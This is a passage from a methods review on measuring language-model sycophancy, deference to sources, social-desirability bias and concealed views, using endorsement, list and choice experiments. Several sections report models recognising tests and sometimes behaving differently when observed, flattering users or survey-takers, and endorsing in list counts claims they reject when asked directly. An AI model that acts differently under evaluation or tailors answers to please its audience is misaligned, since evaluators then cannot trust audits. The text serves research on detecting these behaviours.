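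| Model | Rise with a "verified source" (points) | Rise with an "expert" user (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok-4.20 would look almost impossible to mislead if it were tested only on users' claims, but claims attributed to a source moved it more. This difference is hard to justify on the evidence, because anyone can type "verified source" or "domain expert", and the prompt gave no track record for either. One plausible explanation is that training against sycophancy taught some models to discount first-person claims without teaching them to weigh claims in general. That doesn't fit every model, since in Qwen3.5-27B the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's.

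These results seem to conflict with the October study, in which models that deferred less to users also deferred less to sources. The two studies had no models in common and each tested only a few, so both patterns may be real. Both studies also intervened inside open-weight models and found that the two kinds of deference partly overlap.

Whether a model looks sycophantic also depends on which source the user is compared with. *BASIL* asks for a probability with no outside opinion, then with the opinion of an unspecified third party, then with that party replaced by "I". It counts the change between the last two answers as sycophancy, reasoning that the third party's opinion already carries whatever evidence a bare opinion has. The user may well move the model more than such an anonymous party does, as she did compared with the acquaintance in the October study, but she mostly moves it less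 than a "verified" source does. The anonymous party is the fairer match for an ordinary user, but *BASIL* notes that quoting one opinion and no dissent can hint at the user's own leaning. If so, subtracting the third-party shift also removes some of the accommodation, and the measure is too low.

### Recognising the better source and relying on it

A model can defer to the wrong party because it can't tell who is reliable, or because it can tell and doesn't use the information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In the central test, two sources make opposing claims. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swap the two records and change nothing else.

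On a question with two answers, a record of four out of eight is no better than chance. If nothing else in the scenario favours either claim, the odds are 7 to 1 for the claim backed by the better record. A model that picks the likelier claim should then reverse its choice at every swap, which would be an effect of 100 percentage points. This standard is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues, who set no correct answer for these unresolved cases.

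GPT-6 Sol matched it exactly, with an effect of 100 points. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet when asked in a separate prompt which source had the better record, all six models answered correctly at least 98% of the time. A model's ability to say correctly which source deserves trust is therefore poor evidence of what it bases its decisions on.

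GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence. Its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one, which is a sound reason to weigh them differently. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 44 points when only the order of the reports changed, which is an instrument effect.

The weights also depended on the prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Arranging those facts as a structured record added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below one point with every prompt. So a model that follows a poorly informed user may have the information it needs to discount that user's view but not use it unless the prompt makes it salient. This failure of reasoning would look like sycophancy in any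 test that only counts agreement.

### Endorsement experiments and author labels

Political scientists use a similar design when they can't safely ask people what they think of a group. In an *endorsement experiment*, researchers randomly assign respondents to rate a policy either on its own or with a sentence saying that the group supports it. The difference between the two sets of ratings indicates how respondents regard the group. Researchers have used the method to estimate support for militant groups in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

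Source experiments on models have the same structure as endorsement experiments in political science. They keep a claim fixed, vary who endorses it, and use the difference in answers to measure the endorser's influence. Both share a weakness, which is that an endorsement can also give information about the claim. Political scientists who want to measure attitudes towards a group have to assume that its endorsement tells respondents nothing new about the policy. But if a trade union backs a wage bill, respondents may infer that the bill is generous. When a model answers a factual question, the information in an endorsement should affect the answer, and only influence beyond that is suspect. Cues about the asker add a complication that endorsement experiments normally lack, because the endorser is also the person who will read the answer.

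Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran something close to an endorsement experiment on opinions. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one that named no author and nine that attributed the statement to a source such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named model. The wording of each statement stayed the same across conditions, and the experiment produced 192,000 ratings.

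Without a label for the author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Calling the author an LLM changed the overall averages by less than a point, but calling the author "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, including by 6.2 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

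In two examples, the models' explanations suggest that they rated whether a view suited its author instead of rating the statement itself. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", because it expected a Chinese person to hold the opposite view. Grok 2 gave a text in favour of universal public healthcare 95%, then 0% once the author was American, because the proposal did not match the American system. If the models had treated the label as evidence, it should if anything have raised their scores, since support from someone expected to disagree is usually worth more. These explanations are self-reports, and the cases are single examples chosen for illustration, so they don't prove that the same thing caused the average drop. They do show that a label can change the question a model answers, which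 is different from both weighing evidence and pleasing the user.

### Questions without a right answer

To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need the probability that the source would make the claim if the claim were true and the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. For trivia, we can estimate both from the source's track record. Nobody can compile a track record for "Should the minimum wage go up?", because there is no agreed answer to score people against.

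Even rough figures show why a political identity is weak evidence here. Suppose 78% of conservatives would oppose an increase if it were a bad policy and 75% would oppose it even if it were a good one. A conservative's opposition is then only 1.04 times as likely if the policy is bad as if it is good, so a model that was 75% in favour should fall to 74%. To fall to 25%, it would need a source nine times as likely to oppose a bad increase as a good one. Figures like these make it hard to defend the reversals that party labels produced in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment as updating on evidence.

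But the figures are invented, and someone who thinks conservatives are better judges of economic policy would choose different ones. The disagreement about values then becomes a disagreement about likelihoods, which Bayes' rule can't settle.

Part of the wage question is factual. A restaurant owner who says he let two people go after the last increase has given some evidence about jobs, and a model can take it into account without giving less weight to low pay. On personal questions, the user is often the best source. Whether to accept a job abroad depends partly on what the user values, so good advice should differ between users.

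*BASIL* tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent, since there is no right answer to check them against. For a moral judgement, it asks the model how probable it is that an act is immoral, and how probable some further fact would be if the act were immoral and if it weren't. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it should be that the act is immoral given that fact, and compares this with the probability the model states after learning it. Adding the user's opinion mostly widened the gap in models that already updated too much, but pressure from the user can narrow it in a model that updates too little, because the two errors offset each other.

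A model can update consistently from any starting probability. If the prompt already contains a cue about the asker when researchers elicit the first probability, the model may fit that probability to her and still follow Bayes' rule perfectly at every later step.

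## Does the survey itself act as an audience?

A multiple-choice opinion question looks like part of a survey, which gives a model a clue about who is asking even when the prompt doesn't mention them. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study mostly guessed that a researcher was asking, and gave the format as their reason. A model that recognises a test may adjust its answers to suit the people running it. The format can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to the audience, as when a model favours whichever option comes first. Researchers have to deal with these problems separately, by hiding the purpose of the test for the first and shuffling the options for the second.

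### Identical applicants, equal ranks

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) measured both how models made decisions and what they thought a request was for. They gave five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases in which only the person's name signalled race and gender. In one part of the study, the models ranked sets of four applications and were allowed to tie those that deserved equal priority. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, once with a list of five possible purposes and once without a list.

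| The four applications in a set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test (from a list) | Called a fairness test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same content, names from one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names from four racial groups ("disguised") | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group ("placebo") | 0% | 74% | 5% |

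The four applications had the same content and the prompt allowed ties, so a tie was the right answer. The models tied the hobby sets just as often, and they had no reason to hide a preference between hobbies, so the ties in the top row don't show that the models spot a bias test and hide their preference by declaring a tie.

The ties don't show that the models lack a preference, either, because a model that was hiding one would have produced the same ranking. Every set that the models reliably recognised as a fairness test also contained identical applications, so the ties could come from the recognition or from the identical applications. To separate the two, a researcher could, for instance, state in half of the disguised sets that they belong to a fairness test and see whether the gap between groups changes.

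Evidence about preferences therefore has to come from the disguised sets. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so a bias would show up in the average over many sets but not in any single one. Over 750 hiring sets, the gap between Black and white applicants was smaller than 0.052 of a rank position. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported a gap of 0.067 for Asian claimants. The lending and medical data were too imprecise to rule out a gap of that size. They also planted known biases in the medical rankings to test the method. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less.

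### Asking a model what a request was for

The list of purposes seems to have suggested the answer "fairness test" to the models. They called the disguised sets fairness tests 70% of the time when they had a list and 2% of the time when they did not. Results from the placebo sets suggest that the higher figure is the wrong one. These sets could not test for demographic bias, because all their applicants had names from the same racial group and gender, yet the models chose "fairness test" from the list for 74% of them. Random choices among the five purposes would have given 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "fairness test" for 96% of the applications it had judged singly, while none of the models' open answers about single applications mentioned one.

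The open question has weaknesses too. The researchers scored the replies with a keyword rule that they had not independently validated. The models also described the hobby sets as fairness tests exactly as often as the racial ones, so they probably recognise a set of near-identical applications, whatever the difference between them. Both questions came in a separate session, so they show what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it noticed anything while ranking.

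Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, address the problem of suggestion by comparing tests with real use. They show a model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations, and ask several questions about where each one came from. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the questions make a model more likely to say "test" about every transcript, all the scores rise together and the AUROC stays the same. It can change if the questions raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

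The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The ability to recognize tests is therefore common and seems to be improving, though it is still far from perfect. The scores also depend on which real conversations the researchers use. Transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use to every model that judged them, so a benchmark that relied heavily on them could overstate how well models spot tests.

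Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on how often a model recognises a test, and unprompted remarks as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it covered, a simple classifier using only the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

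Some models have behaved differently when they believed someone was observing them. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that detecting a test and acting differently because of it don't always go together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. A high rate of test recognition is a good reason to check an audit's results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

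### Answers that look good

People who know that someone is assessing them tend to describe themselves favourably. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar tendency in eight models, each given a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for every batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at once instead of one, it rated itself as more extraverted, open, conscientious and agreeable, and as less neurotic. The average shift was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large.

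Salecha and colleagues think that larger batches of questions make it more obvious to a model that it is taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could all identify the survey from five items more than 90% of the time. Another possible explanation is that answers within a batch influence each other, so that a model that has just called itself kind goes on to call itself organised. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey moved its answers about as far as a five-item batch did, even when it saw only one item, which supports the recognition explanation. Recognition doesn't explain the size of the shift in every model, though. Between batches of one and ten items, the two Claude 3 models moved by 0.29 and 0.62 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by 1.06.

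Some of the shift probably came from a tendency to agree with the survey items. When the researchers rewrote the items as negations, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people, first with an instruction to be honest and then with an instruction to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted significantly in the flattering direction on all five traits, for a total of 45 shifts. The researchers then had the models choose the more accurate of two equally flattering statements about different traits, such as (in an invented example) being punctual and being imaginative. Only four of the 45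 shifts remained significant in this format.

The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, partly because it collected half as many answers. The models were explicitly told to fake, so the experiment shows how much faking each format allows, not how much models do without being told to. The method would be harder to use for political statements, because a conservative and a progressive would disagree about which of two statements is more flattering to endorse. Researchers would have to balance each pair for every audience whose influence they wanted to rule out.

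Survey researchers also reduce flattering answers by hiding the purpose of a question. In a factorial survey, respondents judge short descriptions of people or situations (*vignettes*) in which several details vary at random, so that a sensitive detail such as nationality is only one of many. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave each of four such surveys to about 500 people and to 11 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. One survey asked respondents to imagine being a landlord and say how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans. The six models that had gone through post-training rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher.

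On a separate multiple-choice benchmark, however, all 11 models leaned towards stereotyped answers when the text didn't settle the question. Weeber and colleagues conclude that words like "trans" trigger the polite answers models learn in post-training, so a vignette doesn't hide its purpose from a model as it does from a person. Llama 70B fits this explanation, since it rated trans women 0.18 points lower before post-training and 0.05 higher after it. Mistral 7B fits it less well, because the base model already rated them 0.17 points higher. Post-training also had mixed effects on the benchmark, lowering the overall bias score in both Qwen models that the researchers could compare and raising it in Mistral 7B and Llama 8B. The explanation is plausible for some models, but the researchers didn't test it by training models themselves or examining their internals.

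In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, where only names signalled race, the five newer models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale. The difference was in the same direction as in the vignettes, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Order, wording and typos

Vohra and Ravikiran also measured how much an application gained from its place in the list. In the disguised sets, applications that came first gained 0.11 of a rank position, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The interval around the difference includes zero, so the position effect was at least comparable to the demographic effect but not reliably larger. Both effects are small, but an audit that always listed the white applicant first would have recorded the position effect as a preference for white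 applicants.

One of the researchers' own checks had a similar flaw. After they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white applicants, but the check had happened to assign weaker applications to the Black names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01. Having the models answer through function calls, as a deployed program would, also made no detectable difference.

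People answering surveys tend to agree with statements and, in written surveys, to favour options near the top of a list. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for five such habits, using 2,578 pairs of original and altered survey questions. No model matched the human pattern on all five, and all of them changed their answers significantly when the researchers added typos or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human ratings, reacted less than their base models to changes that sway people, but in most comparisons they reacted more to the typos.

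A researcher therefore can't assume that a correction designed for human respondents will work on a model. According to Weeber and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Rupprecht and colleagues again found some similarities between models and people, along with substantial differences. In the newer models, the effect of a prompt's form seems to vary with the model and the task. Rewording barely changed the hiring scores in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, while changing only the order of the reports swayed Qwen3.5-27B in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

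### Forced and open answers

Many political quizzes have no neutral option, and models often decline to pick a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave models the Political Compass Test had used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, ten models chose a valid option between 0% and 76% of the time, depending on the model. In most of the other replies they examined, the models said that an AI has no opinions, and in many they gave arguments for both sides.

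The models answered inconsistently even when forced to choose. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for their "view", "opinion" or "thoughts" on each of the 62 propositions, and varied the wording in other small ways. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. When the models instead wrote free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way, so the multiple-choice format seems to have encouraged agreement. On the economic propositions, about two thirds of the changes were from a left-wing to a right-wing answer. Part of the left-wing lean that forced-choice quizzes record may therefore come from the format.

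Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording of the multiple-choice prompt, so their overall direction was steadier than their individual answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on similar grounds, citing research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across different tests. But if those tests share a question format, they also share any cues it gives about who is asking, so their agreement can't show how a model would answer someone who wasn't running a survey.

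Newer models still answer differently in conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel's six models picked an option when the prompt required one, but Claude Opus 4.8 mostly declined to take a position on abortion in Timoneda's conversations. The models and topics differ, so the format can't account for the whole gap. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting claims about the models' opinions to that setting.

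## Can a list experiment reveal views a model will not state?

When a model refuses to answer or replies politely on a sensitive topic, researchers learn little about how it would treat that topic elsewhere. Political scientists have the same problem with people, who may not admit to prejudice or to selling their vote. One of their solutions is the list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

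### How the method works on people

*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) explains the method with a well-known example from the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey in the United States. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group three things that might upset people: a higher petrol tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes, and companies polluting the environment. Another group heard the same three and one more, a black family moving in next door. Everyone reported only how many upset them.

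The three shared items are the cover items, and the added one is the sensitive item. Since chance decided who heard which list, the groups should feel much the same about the cover items, and any gap between their average counts should come from the sensitive one:

share upset by the sensitive item = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

With invented averages of 2.2 and 2.1, the estimate would be 10%.

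This works only under two assumptions, which Blair and Imai call *no design effect* and *no liars*. The first is that adding the sensitive item does not change how many cover items a respondent counts. It fails if, for example, the petrol tax stops seeming upsetting once a respondent has compared it with something worse. The second is that respondents count the sensitive item truthfully.

People have a reason to be truthful because most counts don't reveal their answer about the new neighbours. A respondent who answers 2 to the long list may dislike two of the cover items, or one of them and the neighbours. Only a 0 (nothing upset her) or a 4 (everything did) reveals her answer. Researchers therefore choose cover items so that few people will be upset by all of them or none of them.

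*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 264 list experiments from 92 papers with direct questions on the same subjects. People hid less than researchers had expected. On topics where the researchers predicted underreporting, direct answers were on average only 3.5 percentage points below the list estimates, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The gap was 8.4 points for vote buying and statistically indistinguishable from zero for prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation. But people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14.2 points when asked directly.

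Hiding individual answers makes a list experiment less precise than a direct question. Answers to the cover items vary, which adds noise, and only half of the sample sees the sensitive item. Blair and colleagues put the variance of a typical list experiment at about 14 times that of a direct question, so it would take 28,000 respondents to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. With 1,000 respondents, the list is likely to come closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points.

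Of the 166 list experiments with enough information to check, 160 passed a statistical test for design effects. But researchers may not have published the ones that failed, and for most of these topics nobody knows the true figure. Blair and colleagues add that if a list experiment's assumptions don't hold, the gap between the list and the direct question shows only that the two ways of asking produce different answers.

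An older remedy, *randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, hides individual answers behind chance. In the version that *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes, a respondent answers truthfully with probability p and otherwise lets a coin decide between yes and no. If π is the true share of people with the sensitive trait, the share who say yes is

share of yes answers = p × π + (1 − p) / 2

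With p at one half and 40% of people saying yes, π, the estimated share with the trait, is 30%. Someone with the trait says yes 75% of the time and someone without it 25% of the time, so a single yes only triples the odds that the respondent has it. Privacy researchers design such schemes to limit the ratio between these two rates, as *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains.

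A list experiment needs only a list, so it would be less awkward to use with a chat model than randomised response, which needs a coin toss that the interviewer can't see. If the model writes down the result, the interviewer can see it in the transcript, and if an outside program tosses the coin, the result has to appear in the prompt.

### Four sensitive claims among plain facts

Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, gave a list experiment to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The short list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (two plus two equals five, the Earth is flat). The long list added one of four claims, that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". The prompt presented the task as an academic survey and asked only for the number of statements the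 model agreed with. For each model and claim, he compared 100 answers to the short list with 100 to the long one, shuffling the statements every time.

A model might report a larger number just because the list is longer. To check this, Chupilkin ran a placebo version in which the added statement was false: "The Sun rises in the West". The average count did not change in any of the three models.

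He then asked about the same claims directly, 100 times as a yes/no question and 100 times as a rating of agreement from 0 to 100.

| Model | Claims that raised the list count | Claims it approved in yes/no answers | Claims it rated above 50 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

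Chupilkin concludes that Sonnet and Gemini approve of things they won't endorse when asked directly, while GPT-5 gives consistent answers however he asks. He describes the results as "latent evaluative tendencies" that might affect what a model does in other settings, and doesn't claim they are beliefs in the human sense.

However, the table compares formats with different thresholds. In the list experiment, any count reliably above the control group's is evidence of approval, even if the model includes the claim in only a third of its answers. On the rating scale, the average has to pass 50 to count as approval. Ratings above zero were more common than yes answers, so some of the approval that looks hidden may have appeared on the scale as what Chupilkin classed as weak tolerance. A fairer comparison would set each claim's list estimate against its share of yes answers, since both are shares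 of answers, and report the gap with its uncertainty.

### What a count of three gives away

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model always answers 2 to the short list, and that when the list includes the claim about torture it answers 3 in 35 of 100 draws and 2 in the rest. The average counts are 2.35 and 2, so the estimated approval is 35%. Because the short list always gives 2, all of the uncertainty comes from the long one:

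standard error = √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.048

The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 44%. If the cover items had varied as much as they typically do in human surveys, the standard error for the same number of answers would have been about 0.13.

A direct yes/no question answered yes 35 times out of 100 would also have a standard error of 0.048. The list is this precise because all three models presumably agree with exactly two of the cover statements every time. A count of 3 then means that the model has counted the torture statement, so the list does not conceal its answer. Chupilkin mixed true and false statements to keep counts away from the top and bottom of the range, as methodologists advise. That advice assumes that respondents disagree about the cover items, but models are not expected to disagree about factual statements like the one about dolphins.

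If the list doesn't hide the model's answers, something else must explain why Sonnet counted claims that it rejected when asked directly. A model may not work out that a count of 3 reveals its answer, so it could respond as though the list were private. A simpler explanation is that training discouraged the model from answering "yes" to a question about torture but not from answering "3" to a list. Its habit of giving polite answers would then fail to carry over to an unfamiliar format, without any attempt to hide a view.

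Blair and colleagues' theory of why people misreport helps to distinguish these explanations. In their theory, a respondent misreports only if she has an audience in mind, thinks it can work out her answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects to be worse off for giving another. A list experiment removes the second condition by making the answer hard to work out. It can't help if the misreporting doesn't depend on who can see the answer. Some trained habits may be like this, since models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* deferred to users about as much when the users wouldn't see the reply.

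The list also leaves the sensitive words in the prompt. If such words trigger a model's polite answers, as Weeber and colleagues argue, a list that includes "torture" should do so too. Sonnet's counts rose anyway, so the form of the reply may matter more than the words in the question, at least for this model. GPT-5's consistency could have a different cause. A model that reasons before it replies may judge each statement in turn and add up the results, which makes the list a series of direct questions.

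Researchers could test whether concealment matters by running the experiment with two sets of cover items. One would be Chupilkin's facts, with which a count of 3 reveals the model's answer on the sensitive item. The other would be harmless statements that the model accepts in about half of its trial runs, such as "Tea is better than coffee", so that a count of 3 could come about in many ways. If the estimated approval is similar with both sets, concealment isn't what produces it. If it is higher with the varying items, the model's answers depend on whether someone can work them out. The varying items would require about eight times as many draws for the same precision, which is much easier to do with models than with people. The researchers would also have to check that the model accepts the harmless statements just as often when torture is on the list.

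### What the false placebo misses

List length can bias people's counts. In a face-to-face survey in Singapore, Riambau and Ostwald (2020, *Placebo statements in list experiments*) found that a longer list raised the counts of respondents with little education, whatever the added item. They recommend adding a statement that must be false to the control group's list, so that both groups see the same number of items. Chupilkin instead used his false statement in a separate comparison. The null result is good evidence that length alone doesn't raise these models' counts.

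The placebo, that the Sun rises in the West, is plainly false, so it can't show how the models treat statements that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. A model might count a vague claim unless it can find a reason to reject it, and claims that something can *sometimes* be justified are hard to reject. The count would then rise for torture but not for the placebo, even if the model didn't secretly approve of torture. Blair and Imai's test for design effects wouldn't detect this either, because it checks for impossible results, such as a negative share of respondents, and an item counted by default produces the same results as an endorsed one.

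A better placebo would be a debatable statement that the model sometimes rejects when asked directly. The model should also have no reason to conceal its answer. Suppose a model agrees that cats make better pets than dogs in 20% of direct answers, but a list experiment estimates its agreement at 50%. The list format would then be inflating agreement even with a harmless claim, so a similar gap for torture would not be evidence of concealment.

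Researchers could also test the opposite claim. A model that counts "Torture can sometimes be justified" in 35% of its answers should count "Torture can never be justified" in at most 65%. If it counts the second statement in 90%, the shares total 125%, which is impossible for a consistent respondent, so the list must have inflated at least one.

*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) recommends asking a direct question alongside a list experiment whenever possible, because the answers together can test the assumptions behind the list. People who openly admit to something should also count it on a list, so adding the sensitive item to the list should raise their average count by exactly one. Gemini and GPT-5 approved of mass surveillance when Chupilkin asked them directly, so their list estimates for surveillance should be at least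 as high as their shares of yes answers to the direct question. A lower figure would mean that the models under-count on lists.

### A moral view or a statement of fact

The wording of the sensitive claims may also have changed what the models were answering. Someone who would ban torture everywhere might still accept that it "can sometimes be justified", because she can imagine an extreme case. The sentence reads like another proposition to mark true or false when it appears in a list between claims about the shape of the Earth and the classification of dolphins, but more like a request for moral approval when it is asked alone as a yes/no question. A model could then say no to the question and count the claim on the list without contradicting itself.

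Chupilkin's description uses both of these readings. He asks the model how many statements it agrees with, but his formula defines the count as the number "judged correct". The two are the same for plain facts but can differ for moral claims.

To keep the context constant, a researcher could show the model the same five statements in both conditions, asking for a total in one and a separate yes or no to each in the other. Any difference would then come from the form of the reply. Replacing the factual cover items with policy opinions would make the list more uniform, and a claim like "Police should be allowed to torture a suspect who has hidden a bomb" would be harder to read as purely theoretical. The topic might still trigger a trained refusal, but the answer would be easier to interpret.

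### One model is not a sample of respondents

In a survey of people, an estimate of 35% means that about a third of respondents hold the view. Blair and colleagues' account assumes that each respondent has one true answer, which she may or may not reveal. Repeated draws from a model all come from the same system and differ because the software picks words partly at random, so a figure of 35% is the rate at which one prompt produces a particular answer. That rate might reflect a hidden approval that comes out in some draws, but a model with no settled answer could produce the same rate.

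More draws would make the estimate more precise but no more general. With 10,000 answers to the long list, the standard error in the example above falls from 0.048 to 0.005, yet a small change to the instructions could still move the rate by 20 points. Rewording alone reversed many answers in Röttger and colleagues' tests. Chupilkin accepts this limit and treats his results as conditional on his prompt and settings. To generalize beyond one wording, a study would need to sample wordings as well as answers. It might write 20 versions of the prompt, draw 50 answers to each list with every version, and calculate the uncertainty from how much the estimate varies between versions.

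The finding that holds up is that Sonnet's and Gemini's answers depended on the format. Both models rejected some claims when they had to say yes or no but accepted them as part of a count, so their direct answers are an incomplete guide to how they will treat the same claims elsewhere. The surveillance result is the most robust because Gemini and GPT-5 approved of surveillance in all three formats, which also means that those two models weren't hiding their approval.

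The experiment also kept the audience fixed, since every prompt mentioned an academic survey. Researchers could add cues that the asker is conservative or progressive to both the lists and the direct questions, then check whether the model shifts less towards the asker's views when it gives only a count. This would help test for audience-tracking, provided that the cover items concealed the model's answer.

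### Do the counts predict behaviour?

Hidden approval matters mainly if it affects what a model does, which Chupilkin didn't test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a list experiment on six small and mid-sized models and compared the results with measured behaviour. In one of their four tests, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each exam subject. They also asked the model how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, with the measured behaviour sometimes on the list and sometimes left off. If models knew how they behaved but wouldn't admit it, the list estimates should have been higher in the situations where they misbehaved more.

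The average correlation between the list experiment's estimates and the measured rates was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.10. The method also used about half of the model queries the study spent on predictions, so Blandfort and Pawar dropped it before testing larger models.

This doesn't refute Chupilkin's result. The two studies used different models, and Blandfort and Pawar asked about conduct, while he asked about moral claims. Correlation also can't detect a uniform change. If the list had raised every model's reported misbehaviour by 20 points in every situation, the estimates would have been closer to the truth wherever models had understated it, but the correlation would have stayed the same. Still, Blandfort and Pawar's finding weakens the case for using list experiments to find what drives a model's decisions. A list can at best reveal what a respondent knows but won't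 say, and these models may have been unable to predict which situations would make them misbehave.

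## Can choice experiments recover what drives a model's decisions?

A choice experiment, also known as conjoint analysis, uses the options a model picks as evidence, whereas a list experiment relies on what the model reports about itself, even if the report is only a number. The researcher gives the model many sets of options, such as pairs of job applicants, varies their attributes at random, and works out from the choices how much each attribute counted. The asker usually stays the same throughout, so the method doesn't test whether the model adjusts its answers to who is asking.

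### Separating features that usually go together

Suppose a model screens real job applications and mostly prefers people from famous universities. Those applicants may also have better references and more experience, so any of these attributes could explain its choices. In a choice experiment, the researcher writes the applications and sets each attribute independently at random. An applicant from a famous university is then as likely as any other to have poor references. Over many pairs of applications, the other attributes even out, and if the model still prefers the famous university, the university itself must be affecting its choices.

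Choice experiments also force trade-offs. A model that rates attributes one at a time can rate all of them as important, but when one applicant has more experience and the other has better references, it has to favor one attribute over the other.

### From choices to weights

Suppose each attribute can be low, medium or high, coded as −1, 0 and 1. For each pair, the researcher subtracts applicant B's level from applicant A's, which gives a difference d between −2 and 2. A logistic regression then relates the differences to the choices:

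log-odds of choosing A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

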